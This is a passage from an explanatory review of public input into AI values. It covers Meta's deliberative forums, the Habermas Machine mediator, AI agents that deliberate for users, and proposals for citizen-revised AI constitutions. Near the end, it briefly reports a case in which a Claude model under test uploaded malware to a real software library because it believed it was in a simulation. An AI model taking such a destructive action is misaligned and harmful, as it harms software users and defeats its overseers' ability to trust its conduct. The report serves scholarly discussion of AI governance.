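| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |
| Online activity: Brazil | 7.01 → 6.73 | 7.09 → 6.96 | −0.16 |
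| Germany | 4.04 → 3.92 | 4.98 → 4.97 | −0.11 |
| Spain | 5.74 → 5.88 | 6.07 → 5.97 | 0.24 |
| United States | 5.18 → 5.07 | 5.54 → 5.48 | −0.04 |

Support for using past conversations without telling the user fell in every country, and the net change was statistically significant everywhere except Germany. The American result is the easiest to interpret because participants and the control group started with almost the same level of support. Support fell by nearly a point among participants and by more than a third as much in the control group. The share of American participants who opposed the proposal rose from 36 to 52 per cent.

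Ratings of the other versions of this proposal suggest that participants objected more to secrecy than to chatbots remembering past conversations. After the discussions, Americans rated using past conversations 6.96 on average if the user is informed, and 7.50 if users can also see and delete their chat history. Support for the version with deletion rose significantly relative to the control group in Brazil, Spain and the United States. Chang and colleagues leave participants' arguments to later reports, so the ratings don't show which arguments changed people's minds.

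Opinion on using online activity hardly changed in any country, and the national differences remained. After deliberating, about 65 per cent of Brazilians supported it, compared with 32 per cent of Germans. The proposal did not specify whether the user had given permission, so participants may have made different assumptions. A version that required permission had majority support in all four countries, but its average ratings hardly changed either.

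Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions are also worth knowing, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is a fair point about individuals, but a group's average can also stay the same because people moved in opposite directions or because the group spent little time on the proposal.

Most ratings followed the same pattern as the second proposal's. Comparing participants with the control groups on 36 ratings in four countries gave 144 results, of which 30 were statistically significant. If the forum had no effect, about seven would be significant by chance. So the event did change some opinions, but developers should be wary of relying on any single small shift.

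### What the companies did with the results

Meta's clearest example of a product change comes from an earlier forum about bullying in virtual worlds. Meta says that forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a tool based on automatic speech detection, to people who create public worlds on its Horizon platform. Outsiders can check whether the feature exists, but Meta's statement is the only evidence linking it to the forum.

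The claims about AI are less specific. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says that the results helped a team of designers and product experts choose a more neutral default experience for AI agents, guided features such as user notifications, and informed the company's strategy on chatbot memory. Meta gives no dates, earlier plans or old and new wording for any of these. Only the neutral default is a particular decision, and the rest are general statements of influence. Nobody outside the company can tell what it would have done without the forum.

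Meta's summary is also selective. It reports an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations as long as users are aware. Between 74 and 84 per cent of participants supported this, a large majority, but up to about a quarter did not. A similar share, 73 to 78 per cent, supported limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, with no romantic relationships, but the summary does not mention that result or whether Meta acted on it.

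Neither Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* nor its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports a product change. In Stanford's announcement of the industry-wide results, Cohere's chief AI officer says the findings underscore the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Companies can easily welcome findings that support what they already do, because they do not have to change anything.

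While working on Meta's forums, Kris Rose told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using such input was "very real". After leaving, Rose (2026) wrote in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that many early public-input projects on AI were seen as "nice to have" and easily kept apart from core governance. He was describing the field in general, but nothing in the published design of Meta's forums would prevent the same from happening there. Meta receives the results and decides what to do with them, so the forums count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

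The organisers have responded to some of this criticism. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results and is supporting independent researchers who will evaluate the data. The lab planned calls to tell past participants about the findings and Meta's response. These changes make the forums easier to check, but they don't oblige Meta to adopt anything.

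### Who writes the briefing and the proposals

Participants in a deliberative poll cannot change the survey, because their answers before and after deliberating have to be comparable. Whoever writes the survey's proposals therefore has a lot of influence. Meta chose the four countries in 2023, and it says it develops the educational material with the Stanford lab and other outside experts.

The organisers have several safeguards against bias. An advisory committee vetted the 2023 briefing and supplied many of the experts. The briefing gave arguments for and against each proposal, and participants wrote the questions for the expert panels, so they could ask about something the briefing had left out. Reviewers for the industry-wide forum included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Indian academics. The involvement of six companies also makes it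 harder for any one to design the questions around its own product, though they share an interest in people using AI agents.

These safeguards work better for the briefing than for the choice of proposals. In all three proposals on past conversations, for example, the stated purpose is "to offer the best user experience". None covers the use of conversations to target advertising, Meta's main source of revenue. Participants might have rated a proposal that named this purpose very differently, and an expert's answer in a plenary session could not add one to the survey.

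Organisers could let participants propose some of the options in a first round, as in the Polis consultation for Collective Constitutional AI, and then run the deliberative poll on the resulting list. They could also take the options from a source other than a company. In October 2025 the same lab ran *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI. Legislators also have interests, but these proposals were already public.

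### Do the changes last?

Participants in the 2023 forum took their second survey after the final expert session. Chang and colleagues report no later survey, so the results don't show whether participants' opinions lasted. Meta nonetheless says the forum can provide "lasting direction", and the Stanford lab describes the aim of the industry-wide forum as "durable steers".

Broad values such as transparency may well last longer than opinions about a particular feature, as Meta argues. But people's experience of chatbots was changing quickly. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60 to 71 per cent between the two surveys. The lab could check at little expense whether participants' views last by repeating a few questions when it contacts past participants and asking the control group the same ones.

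### Learning or framing

Participants learned some facts. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or produce false information, rose from 34 to 50 per cent among Americans and from 40 to 60 per cent among Germans. However, slightly fewer Brazilians could identify how chatbots work afterwards than before. The briefing material contained all the answers, so the test shows that people absorbed the material, but not that it was balanced.

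Participants also became more positive about AI, which benefits a company that sells it. The share who thought AI has a positive impact rose in all four countries, for example from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain. But some opinions moved the other way, so the material was not consistently promotional. The share of Americans who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57 to 69 per cent.

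Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tried to distinguish reconsideration from conformity by looking at whether people changed places. Suppose three participants rate a proposal 1, 5 and 9. If they move to 3, 5 and 7, they have come closer together but kept their order, as they might if everyone drifted towards the group's average. If they move to 5, 3 and 7, the final ratings are the same three numbers, but the first two people have swapped places. The researchers measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which in a case without ties is:

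τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

The first change gives τ = 3/3 = 1. The second reverses one of the three pairs, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. In the 2023 forum, participants' τ was lower than the control group's on 93 per cent of the questions, so the event reshuffled opinions more than taking the survey twice did.

This is evidence against simple drift towards the average, but people's positions relative to one another can also change because they answer carelessly or because a one-sided briefing affects some of them more than others. Goyal and colleagues also studied transcripts from 116 group discussions in a 2021 forum for American students. Opinion moved more strongly towards the side that speakers supported when they gave better justifications, while new information made no comparable difference. This is consistent with participants learning from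 reasons, though the study was observational. Gelauff and Goel, who co-wrote the study, also helped to build the platform and write the report on the 2023 forum.

Pressure from other participants is probably not the whole explanation either. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people discussed the forum's questions with a language model instead of a group. Their average shift on each question correlated with the forum participants' shift, and the researchers found no such correlation for people who discussed an unrelated topic with the model. But everyone answered the same questions, so the wording could still have influenced the shifts.

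Researchers could test framing directly by randomly assigning some groups a briefing written by the company's critics and others a briefing written by its supporters, while keeping the proposals and experts the same. If both sets of groups ended with similar opinions, the usual briefing would be much easier to trust. Adding a group that reads the briefing but has no discussion would show how much of any change in opinion comes from the discussion.

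## AI mediators and AI representatives in group discussion

In Meta's forums, software managed the queue of speakers, but people held the discussion and organisers wrote the proposals. Other researchers have given AI a larger role in group discussion. An AI mediator drafts a text that a group might agree on, while an AI representative argues in place of an absent person.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

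The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report testing it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five whose members never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes.

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion with reasons.
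2. The machine drafts several statements on behalf of the whole group, and the members rank them.
3. Each member privately criticises the winning statement.
4. The machine writes revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the members rank those.
5. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The machine combines two language models, which the researchers trained on earlier participants' ratings and rankings. One writes many candidate statements. The other, a personalised reward model, predicts from what each member wrote how much that member would agree with each statement. Software turns these predictions into a ranking for each member and uses the rankings to run a simulated election. Members see only the statements that do best.

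The election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose the question is whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the model predicts these rankings of three statements.

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower it for all elections | Lower it for local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| Two | Keep it at 18 | Lower it for local elections | Lower it for all elections |
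| One | Lower it for local elections | Lower it for all elections | Keep it at 18 |

Only one of the five members ranks the local option first, but it wins because it beats each of the other options by three votes to two. Sometimes the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then compares chains of wins, judging each chain by its weakest win. Near-identical statements don't split the vote, which is useful when one model has written them all.

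Several of the machine's developers discuss it again in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a review by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026). They report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed.

### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants still chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants agreed with them more even after the researchers controlled for length.

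The AI mediator's advantage over the human mediators was modest. The human mediators were amateurs, and the comparison covered only first drafts, because they had no chance to revise after criticism. Tessler and colleagues put less weight on beating human mediators than on making deliberation quick, fair and able to include more people. The AI writes its statements within seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

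The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. The outsiders found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view, although the paper's summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

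Criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have liked it merely because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people, in groups, compare revisions based on their own criticisms with statements that ignored those criticisms. These groups also ranked the revisions higher.

Agreement within groups also rose, by about 8 points on average. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question, so a group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so mediation had some effect beyond exposure to other views. Human mediators seemed to bring groups together about as much in the rounds they won, which suggests that the procedure matters at least as much as the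 AI.

In groups that disagreed at the start, the minority averaged 29 per cent of members. The researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But the majority gained members more often than the minority did, growing in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds compared with 20 to 26 per cent.

### From British politics to AI values

The experiments dealt with social and political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age or privatise the National Health Service, not with how AI systems should behave. Agreement also rose when a representative sample of 200 people used the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly on nine subjects, including immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage.

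The results may not carry over to AI values. Opinions on Brexit did not change in the assembly, probably because people had heard the arguments for years. Few people have thought as long about when a chatbot should break a confidence, so a well-written draft might influence them more. The machine doesn't check facts, and the assembly had no expert testimony, so a misinformed group could endorse a fluent statement based on false information. A developer would also have to turn the group's statement into principles, and a statement that everyone accepts may leave out the hardest trade-off.

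The 2026 review reports no new experiments but discusses several weaknesses. In the simulated election, every member has an equal vote, but a model casts it. Tessler and colleagues warn that the model may wrongly predict the rankings of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest showing members their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. They also acknowledge that participants with a stake in the outcome might misstate their opinions to shift the statement in their favor.

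Nobody has shown that the method works for large groups. For 1,000 residents, the review proposes 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at each level, so the process would be easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions. However, a view held by only one person at each table could disappear in the first round, even though 100 people share it. The reviewers also worry that seeking endorsement from very large groups would produce short, bland statements.

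Palomo Hernández's more basic objection, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, is that members never have to defend their opinions to one another. He also argues that the design treats agreement as the necessary outcome, so a group cannot conclude that its positions are irreconcilable. The second objection is weaker, because a statement can record what a group disagrees about. The first is harder to answer, because although writing in private protects people from social pressure, as the review argues, members encounter each other's reasons only in the machine's words.

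### Sending an agent instead

AI mediation still requires every participant to read, write and return to the discussion. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this requirement with *Habermolt*, a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps a written profile and periodically joins discussions if it judges the profile sufficient. It then writes an opinion and ranks the proposed statements. Users can edit anything their agent has submitted, and a weekly email points them to an action that may have misrepresented them.

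Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions averaged 0.745 when agents wrote them from a person's profile alone and 0.649 when the person had first been interviewed on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete one may already have more unusual views. Still, the results suggest that an agent with little information about a person may present its model's opinion as that person's.

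In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) test AI representatives that argue about AI safety policy. They give each agent an interview on the topic. They suggest that such agents could take part in many more discussions than people have time for, including those that are technical or involve confidential information.

The agent first asks the person for their views, along with two follow-up questions. It then joins a text discussion with other agents, where each sends one message per round. After every round, another AI agent, the Policy Writer, drafts or revises the policy based on what the representatives said.

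The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions about rules for AI swarms, groups of agents that work together with little human direction. A language model also played the people, using invented life stories. The agents in the discussions agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action, while only 35 protected an agent that reports a problem. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90 per cent of their own groups' policies, but also in 69 per cent of other groups' policies. Much of their satisfaction therefore came from rules that almost any group would have written.

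These rules are the closest the study comes to AI values, and no member of the public proposed or judged them. For the remaining experiments, Anthis and colleagues switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, a task that forces a choice. On privacy, for instance, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

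### Measuring influence in 5,947 discussions

To find out what gives an agent influence, the researchers simulated 5,947 budget discussions with five representatives each. They randomly varied the instructions that each simulated person gave their agent, along with the speaking order and the language model behind the agent. They then compared the budget the person wanted with the group's final budget:

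similarity = 100 − ½ × (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

Here p is the percentage the person wanted for a priority and g is the percentage the group gave it. If someone wants to split the privacy budget 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80 points.

A high score does not by itself show that an agent had influence. In this example, someone who wanted 25 per cent for everything would score 100 even if their agent had said nothing. But because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, a consistent difference in scores between agents with long and short messages, for example, is evidence that length affects the outcome.

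Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, named the percentages their person wanted, or spoke later in the round. Arguing more analytically made no significant difference. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence of the five models and Mistral Large had the least. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not differ significantly from one another.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 6,000 discussions in which every representative ran on one of Google's Gemini models. The same instructions mattered, as did speaking order. The table gives the effect sizes from this second run. Each figure in the first two rows is the average effect of a small change multiplied by the full range the researchers tested.

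| Difference between two agents | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Cooperativeness of 1 out of 10 instead of 10 | 3.1 points |
| Asking for the person's own percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.5 points |
| Asking for more than the person wants instead of giving no numbers | 2.1 points |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 points |
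| Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.3 points |

These gains are small on a 100-point scale, but so is the benefit of having an agent at all. In the second run, people's preferred budgets scored an average of 75.0 for similarity to their own group's budget and 68.8 for similarity to the budgets of groups they had not joined. Taking part therefore raised similarity by about 6.2 points, and the difference between very short and very long messages was more than half of that.

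Such advantages would probably go to people who know how to instruct an agent or can pay for a better model. They are also relative, so if everyone told their agent to write at length and refuse to compromise, nobody would necessarily gain influence, and the discussion might well get worse. An organiser could easily prevent some of this by running all the agents on one model, limiting the length of messages and rotating the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest a speaking budget, under which each agent could speak a fixed number of times, when it chose, but nobody has tested whether this would equalise influence.

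Stubbornness in AI representatives is harder to regulate, because a person with detailed and firm views may reasonably want an agent that defends those views persistently. A rule requiring all agents to be equally agreeable would misrepresent that person. An organiser would have to decide how much of an agent's persistence reflects its user's convictions and how much is a tactic.

### What 746 people preferred

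The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and recruited Americans using quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 746 participants. Each participant tried three ways of making a budget, in random order and on different topics.

- In direct discussion, the participant joined four AI agents playing other people, and the Policy Writer drafted the budget.
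- In the representative process, an agent interviewed the participant and took their place in the discussion.
- In the single-AI process, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone.

After trying all three, participants rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Participants also completed separate questionnaires on satisfaction and fairness after each process.

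Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. These are not percentages of participants. They show how far representation moved the average rating from the single-AI level towards the direct-discussion level:

share of gap = (representative − single AI) / (direct − single AI)

Suppose the single AI scores 4.0 for satisfaction and direct discussion scores 5.0. A representative that scores 4.68 closes 68 per cent of the one-point gap. If the corresponding fairness scores are 3.0, 4.0 and 3.82, the share is 82 per cent. The share does not measure the size of the gap, so a representative could also close 68 per cent of a gap too small to matter.

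The real differences, in standard deviations of the ratings, were as follows. The 68 per cent figure matches the satisfaction questionnaire.

| Measure | Representative above single AI | Direct above single AI | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Final 1–10 comparison | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

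The satisfaction result therefore depends a lot on how it was measured. In the final comparison, when participants had all three processes in mind, representatives closed only a little over half the gap. On fairness, the difference between direct discussion and representation was not statistically significant.

Participants generally said their agent had represented them accurately, but differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction. Some may have wanted to take part themselves, and one wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion". Others struggled to keep up with the AI agents when they joined the discussion. Direct discussion also changed people's own preferred budgets slightly more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9. People who send an agent have less chance to learn from the argument, which is much of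 the reason to deliberate.

### What perceived fairness can establish

The ratings show that people found being represented by an agent acceptable in an experiment where little was at stake. They can't show that the process was fair to everyone, because each discussion had only one human participant. The others were simulated and could not object that a longer-winded agent had taken their share of the budget. Real participants might be much less forgiving if they lost an argument to a neighbour's agent. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer it to sending an agent.

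The fairness questionnaire asked, among other things, whether the process had been free of bias and consistently applied. A participant who has watched only one discussion has little basis for an answer, because they cannot tell whether their agent would have done better with other instructions or a later turn.

People can be more satisfied when influence is unequal. The researchers randomly assigned how cooperative each participant's agent was, and people with less cooperative agents leaned more towards representation over direct discussion. In the simulations, less cooperative agents also moved the budget further towards their own side. Developers who tune agents to please their users might therefore make the agents less cooperative, which would disadvantage the other participants.

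Perceived legitimacy also depends on how organisers present a decision. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran a randomised experiment with 181 people on workplace policies such as the minimum wage. Participants who explored a display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of the experiences behind them, saw the decisions as more legitimate than those who had not used it, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their preferences. This is valuable because a group needs its losing side to accept the result, but organisers could also raise fairness ratings with a better display while some agents still had more influence than others.

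A stronger test would put several real people in each group, each with their own agent, and have comparable groups discuss the same question directly. Low and colleagues describe a suitable standard from Jarrett and colleagues, which counts an agent as faithful if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with the represented person present. Researchers could then check whether agents fall short of this standard more often when they represent people who are less educated or rarely use AI. The comparison could also show whether people can manipulate agents to influence the process, a possibility that at least moderately worried 80 per cent of participants in Anthis and colleagues' study.

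## Living constitutions and citizen councils: who may decide and revise

In most projects so far, people gave their input once, and the developer then decided what to do with it. Beltoft and colleagues, of the University of Southern Denmark, describe how citizens could instead keep revising the constitution of a national AI model. By this they mean an open-source model that a country develops for its own public, and their example is Denmark. They argue that without a constitution, such a model would at best inherit norms that the leading AI companies chose. So far they have tested the process only in a simulation.

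### Five properties of a living constitution

A constitution must be stable enough to act as a constraint, but it also has to change over time to keep representing the people it is for. Beltoft and colleagues therefore keep commitments to human rights and democratic values relatively fixed and allow the more practical rules to be revised.

- Iterative: a defined procedure leads from each version to the next, and nobody edits the text silently.
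- Modular: the text has separate sections, so a committee can revise one without rewriting the rest, and another country can borrow it.
- Justifiable: each statement has a traceable source, which lets people challenge the grounds for it.
- Positional: readers can see who wrote the document and for whom.
- Legitimate: representatives of everyone affected take part in writing it, and their opinions carry real weight.

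The researchers suggest that a Danish first draft could start from the professional ethics of doctors, journalists and social workers, and from a 2016 survey of 300,000 Danes, whose top values were the welfare society, freedom and trust. Danish and EU law would set a minimum.

They follow the philosopher Habermas, after whom DeepMind named its mediator, on legitimacy. He held that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion. Few rules for chatbots would meet that standard, so it matters a lot how the process handles disagreement.

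### Settled, contested and underdetermined provisions

Every provision has one of three statuses. It is "settled" if deliberation ended without a material objection, which the researchers expect for most of the text. It is "contested" if people still disagree in good faith after deliberating. The constitution then includes a primary text and at least one minority text, all with equal standing, and notes who proposed each, on what grounds and at what stage. A provision is "underdetermined" if the committee deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the laws of two countries conflict and the answer depends on where the model runs.

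Any participant can ask for contested status, but must show that the disagreement has survived informed discussion, that it belongs to a group and not just individuals, and that it concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle.

Take an invented provision: "If a user under 18 describes self-harm, the model should urge them to tell a parent."

1. Proposal. A father proposes it and cites the advice of a children's charity. A committee of developers and citizens adopts it as settled.
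2. Dispute. An association of young people who grew up in foster care asks for contested status. Its members argue that telling a parent often makes things worse, which the committee does not accept as grounds because research could settle it. They also argue that young people should be free to choose whom they tell. The committee accepts this as a disagreement about values.
3. Minority text. The committee keeps the original wording as the primary text and adds a second version, in which the model urges the user to tell an adult they trust. It records the association's name and reasons.
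4. Review. At the next scheduled review, the parents' organisations say that they now prefer the second version. The committee makes it the primary text, and since nobody still defends the old wording, it marks the provision as settled.

Keeping the minority text gave the reviewers a ready alternative. It also lets anyone check whether the same group's texts keep ending up as the minority version, which would be evidence of a problem with the process. In Collective Constitutional AI, the constitution left out statements that split the opinion groups.

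Beltoft and colleagues want the same committee to write both versions, so that the minority's is as well drafted as the other. They cite dissenting opinions in constitutional courts as a precedent, but dissenting judges write their own opinions, so the association should at least have to approve the minority version. More seriously, the constitution doesn't settle which version the model follows. The model might present both views, follow the primary text unless a particular service chooses the other, or refer the case to a person. Whoever trains or deploys the model makes that choice, so a group could have its text recorded with equal standing without any model ever using it.

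### Testing the process against bad actors

To find out how much sabotage the process could withstand, the researchers simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers held 25 seats, and citizens chosen by lottery held the other 25 for the whole run. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens proposed a provision, and 50 reviewed existing ones and could dispute them. The committee could handle 20 proposals or disputes per round, and the rest waited in a queue.

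Each provision was secretly either harmful or harmless. Honest committee members judged this correctly 85 per cent of the time, while bad ones voted the wrong way 95 per cent of the time. A run passed if at least 90 per cent of the provisions in the final constitution were harmless. The researchers raised the share of bad citizens in steps of five percentage points, ran each step 30 times, and looked for the highest share at which at least 95 per cent of runs passed.

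| Strategy | What bad citizens do | Highest share of bad citizens withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Propose harmful provisions | 55% |
| Mixed | Half use capture, half use dilution | 65% |
| Dilution | Dispute every provision they review | 80% |

Each step had 30 runs and met the standard only if at most one failed, so chance could easily have moved these thresholds by a step. Averages also understate the risk. When 60 per cent of citizens were bad and used capture, more than a quarter of the runs failed, even though the median constitution was 98 per cent harmless. One likely reason is that the lottery sometimes gave bad citizens extra seats for the whole run, which a real committee could avoid by redrawing its members regularly.

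Dilution works by overloading the committee. Averaged over all shares of bad citizens, it left 2,737 items in the queue, compared with 444 under capture, and only 40 per cent of harmless proposals got into the constitution. Even with no bad citizens, the committee was too small: proposals alone used up its capacity, and it ended with 465 items waiting.

### Why the developers' seats matter

These thresholds depend on the assumption that every developer on the committee is honest. The voting figures show why. Suppose 60 per cent of citizens are bad, so that on average they hold 15 of the 25 citizen seats. The expected vote for a harmful provision is:

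15 × 0.95 + 35 × 0.15 = 19.5

It needs 25 votes, so it usually fails. If the lottery had filled all 50 seats, bad citizens would hold about 30 of them:

30 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.15 = 31.5

The provision would then usually pass. By the same calculation, a committee without developers would on average start accepting harmful provisions once about 44 per cent of citizens were bad.

Beltoft and colleagues also varied the developers' share of seats under the mixed strategy. The results below are for heavy attacks, in which at least 75 per cent of citizens were bad.

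| Seats held by developers | Median share of harmless provisions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

The researchers acknowledge that giving developers 75 per cent of the seats takes real power from citizens. They also describe the developers' honesty as a simplifying assumption, but it excludes the danger people worry about most, a company bending the rules in its own interest. If all 25 developers were dishonest and every citizen honest, a harmful provision would get 25 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.15 = 27.5 votes on average and usually pass. The simulation therefore shows how developers could protect the process from citizens, but not the reverse.

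It also assumes that each provision is either harmful or not and that bad actors never coordinate. Real committees would often disagree about what counts as harm, and an organised campaign might do more damage than the same number of people acting separately.

### A citizen council for federal contracts

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a body with more leverage over companies. A lottery would choose a representative council of 100 Americans for two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, the council would select three AI constitutions, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them.

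The council would choose among submitted constitutions rather than draft its own. AI companies, research organisations, universities and members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures could submit candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, would analyse the submissions and test models trained on them. If AI capabilities outgrew a constitution, CAISI could reconvene the council and suggest amendments. Later councils could keep, amend or replace earlier councils' choices.

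Choosing among finished documents is much easier than writing one, and it lets the council judge each constitution as a whole. But a council can only choose from what others submit. Companies have the staff to write polished constitutions, while a citizens' group would first need 100,000 signatures. A company also has to accept only one of the three selected constitutions, so it need not change anything if its own is among them, whereas a Danish citizen could challenge a single sentence.

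Frazier's proposal has the advantage of being enforceable, because a company that ignored the council would lose government business. Beltoft and colleagues can only urge developers to take citizens seriously. Frazier also expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the same standard, which would extend the council's influence.

### Anthropic's invited reviewers

Anthropic revised Claude's constitution in January 2026 with outside advice, but made all the decisions itself. Amanda Askell, who leads its work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text. Anthropic thanks 17 external commenters by name, including legal scholars, AI safety researchers and Catholic clergy. Several Claude models also commented and drafted some passages. The acknowledgements don't show what any of the commenters asked for or whether their requests changed the text.

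In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, one of the 17, said Anthropic had been open about the document not being a constitution in the law-school sense of "constitutive and flowing from the governed". Anthropic says it chose the word partly for what "constitutes" Claude, meaning its character and values.

Anthropic has since held talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups (*Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, 2026). It hopes these talks "might inform" the constitution. One session led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Misaligned behaviour became markedly rarer on several internal tests, though Anthropic does not yet know whether the reminder itself or the pause to call it up made the difference.

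In August 2026, Anthropic invited a small group to a two-day session on rewriting Claude's constitution. *My recent visit to Anthropic* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post by one of the guests, describes his advice that a panel of varied AI models check whether Claude follows the constitution and alert a board of human adjudicators. The board would work like an independent judiciary, with authority over changes and remedies. If Anthropic agreed, people outside the company would have power over the constitution for the first time. The board could hear cases like one described in the Harvard Gazette, in which a Claude model being tested uploaded malware to a real software library while mistakenly believing its surroundings were simulated, arguably breaking one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions.

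Expert readers can find subtle problems in a long document that a panel chosen by lottery might miss. But Anthropic chose its reviewers, who don't represent anyone else and can't require changes. Under the Danish proposal, a group whose objection met the criteria would get its own text into the document, and Frazier's council could refuse to select the document. In W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Askell is asked how she decides who gets a say, and she says she hopes to reach the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States and then other countries. Anthropic would then get advice from a broader range of people, but it would still make the decisions.

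Beltoft and colleagues go further and call the current constitution illegitimate. They object that its parts are hard to separate, and that Anthropic now justifies its values with its own arguments, whereas the 2023 version cited sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The second objection is weaker than it looks because Anthropic chose which parts of those sources to use. The 2023 version therefore had no more public authority than the current one, which gives reasons that outsiders can dispute.

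Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, makes the more basic objection that publishing a document doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it affects. He also criticises Anthropic for never mentioning its 2023 experiment with public input, and concludes that the company ignored evidence that such input works. That evidence was limited because the experiment compared two lists of short principles and didn't test public input on a long, explanatory document. But it did show that asking the public was feasible, and Anthropic didn't repeat it on that scale for the new constitution.

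### Who sets the agenda, decides and can overrule

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for comparing such arrangements. Like Arnstein's ladder, it measures how much power has shifted, but it divides that power into specific roles.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company or government decides alone |
| L1 | Informs a decision that the company or government makes |
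| L2 | Produces a complete decision, which applies unless the authority vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under agreed conditions |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1. They say it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them. The other ratings below apply their definitions to the cases in this section.

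| Process | Sets the agenda | Decides | Can overrule | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
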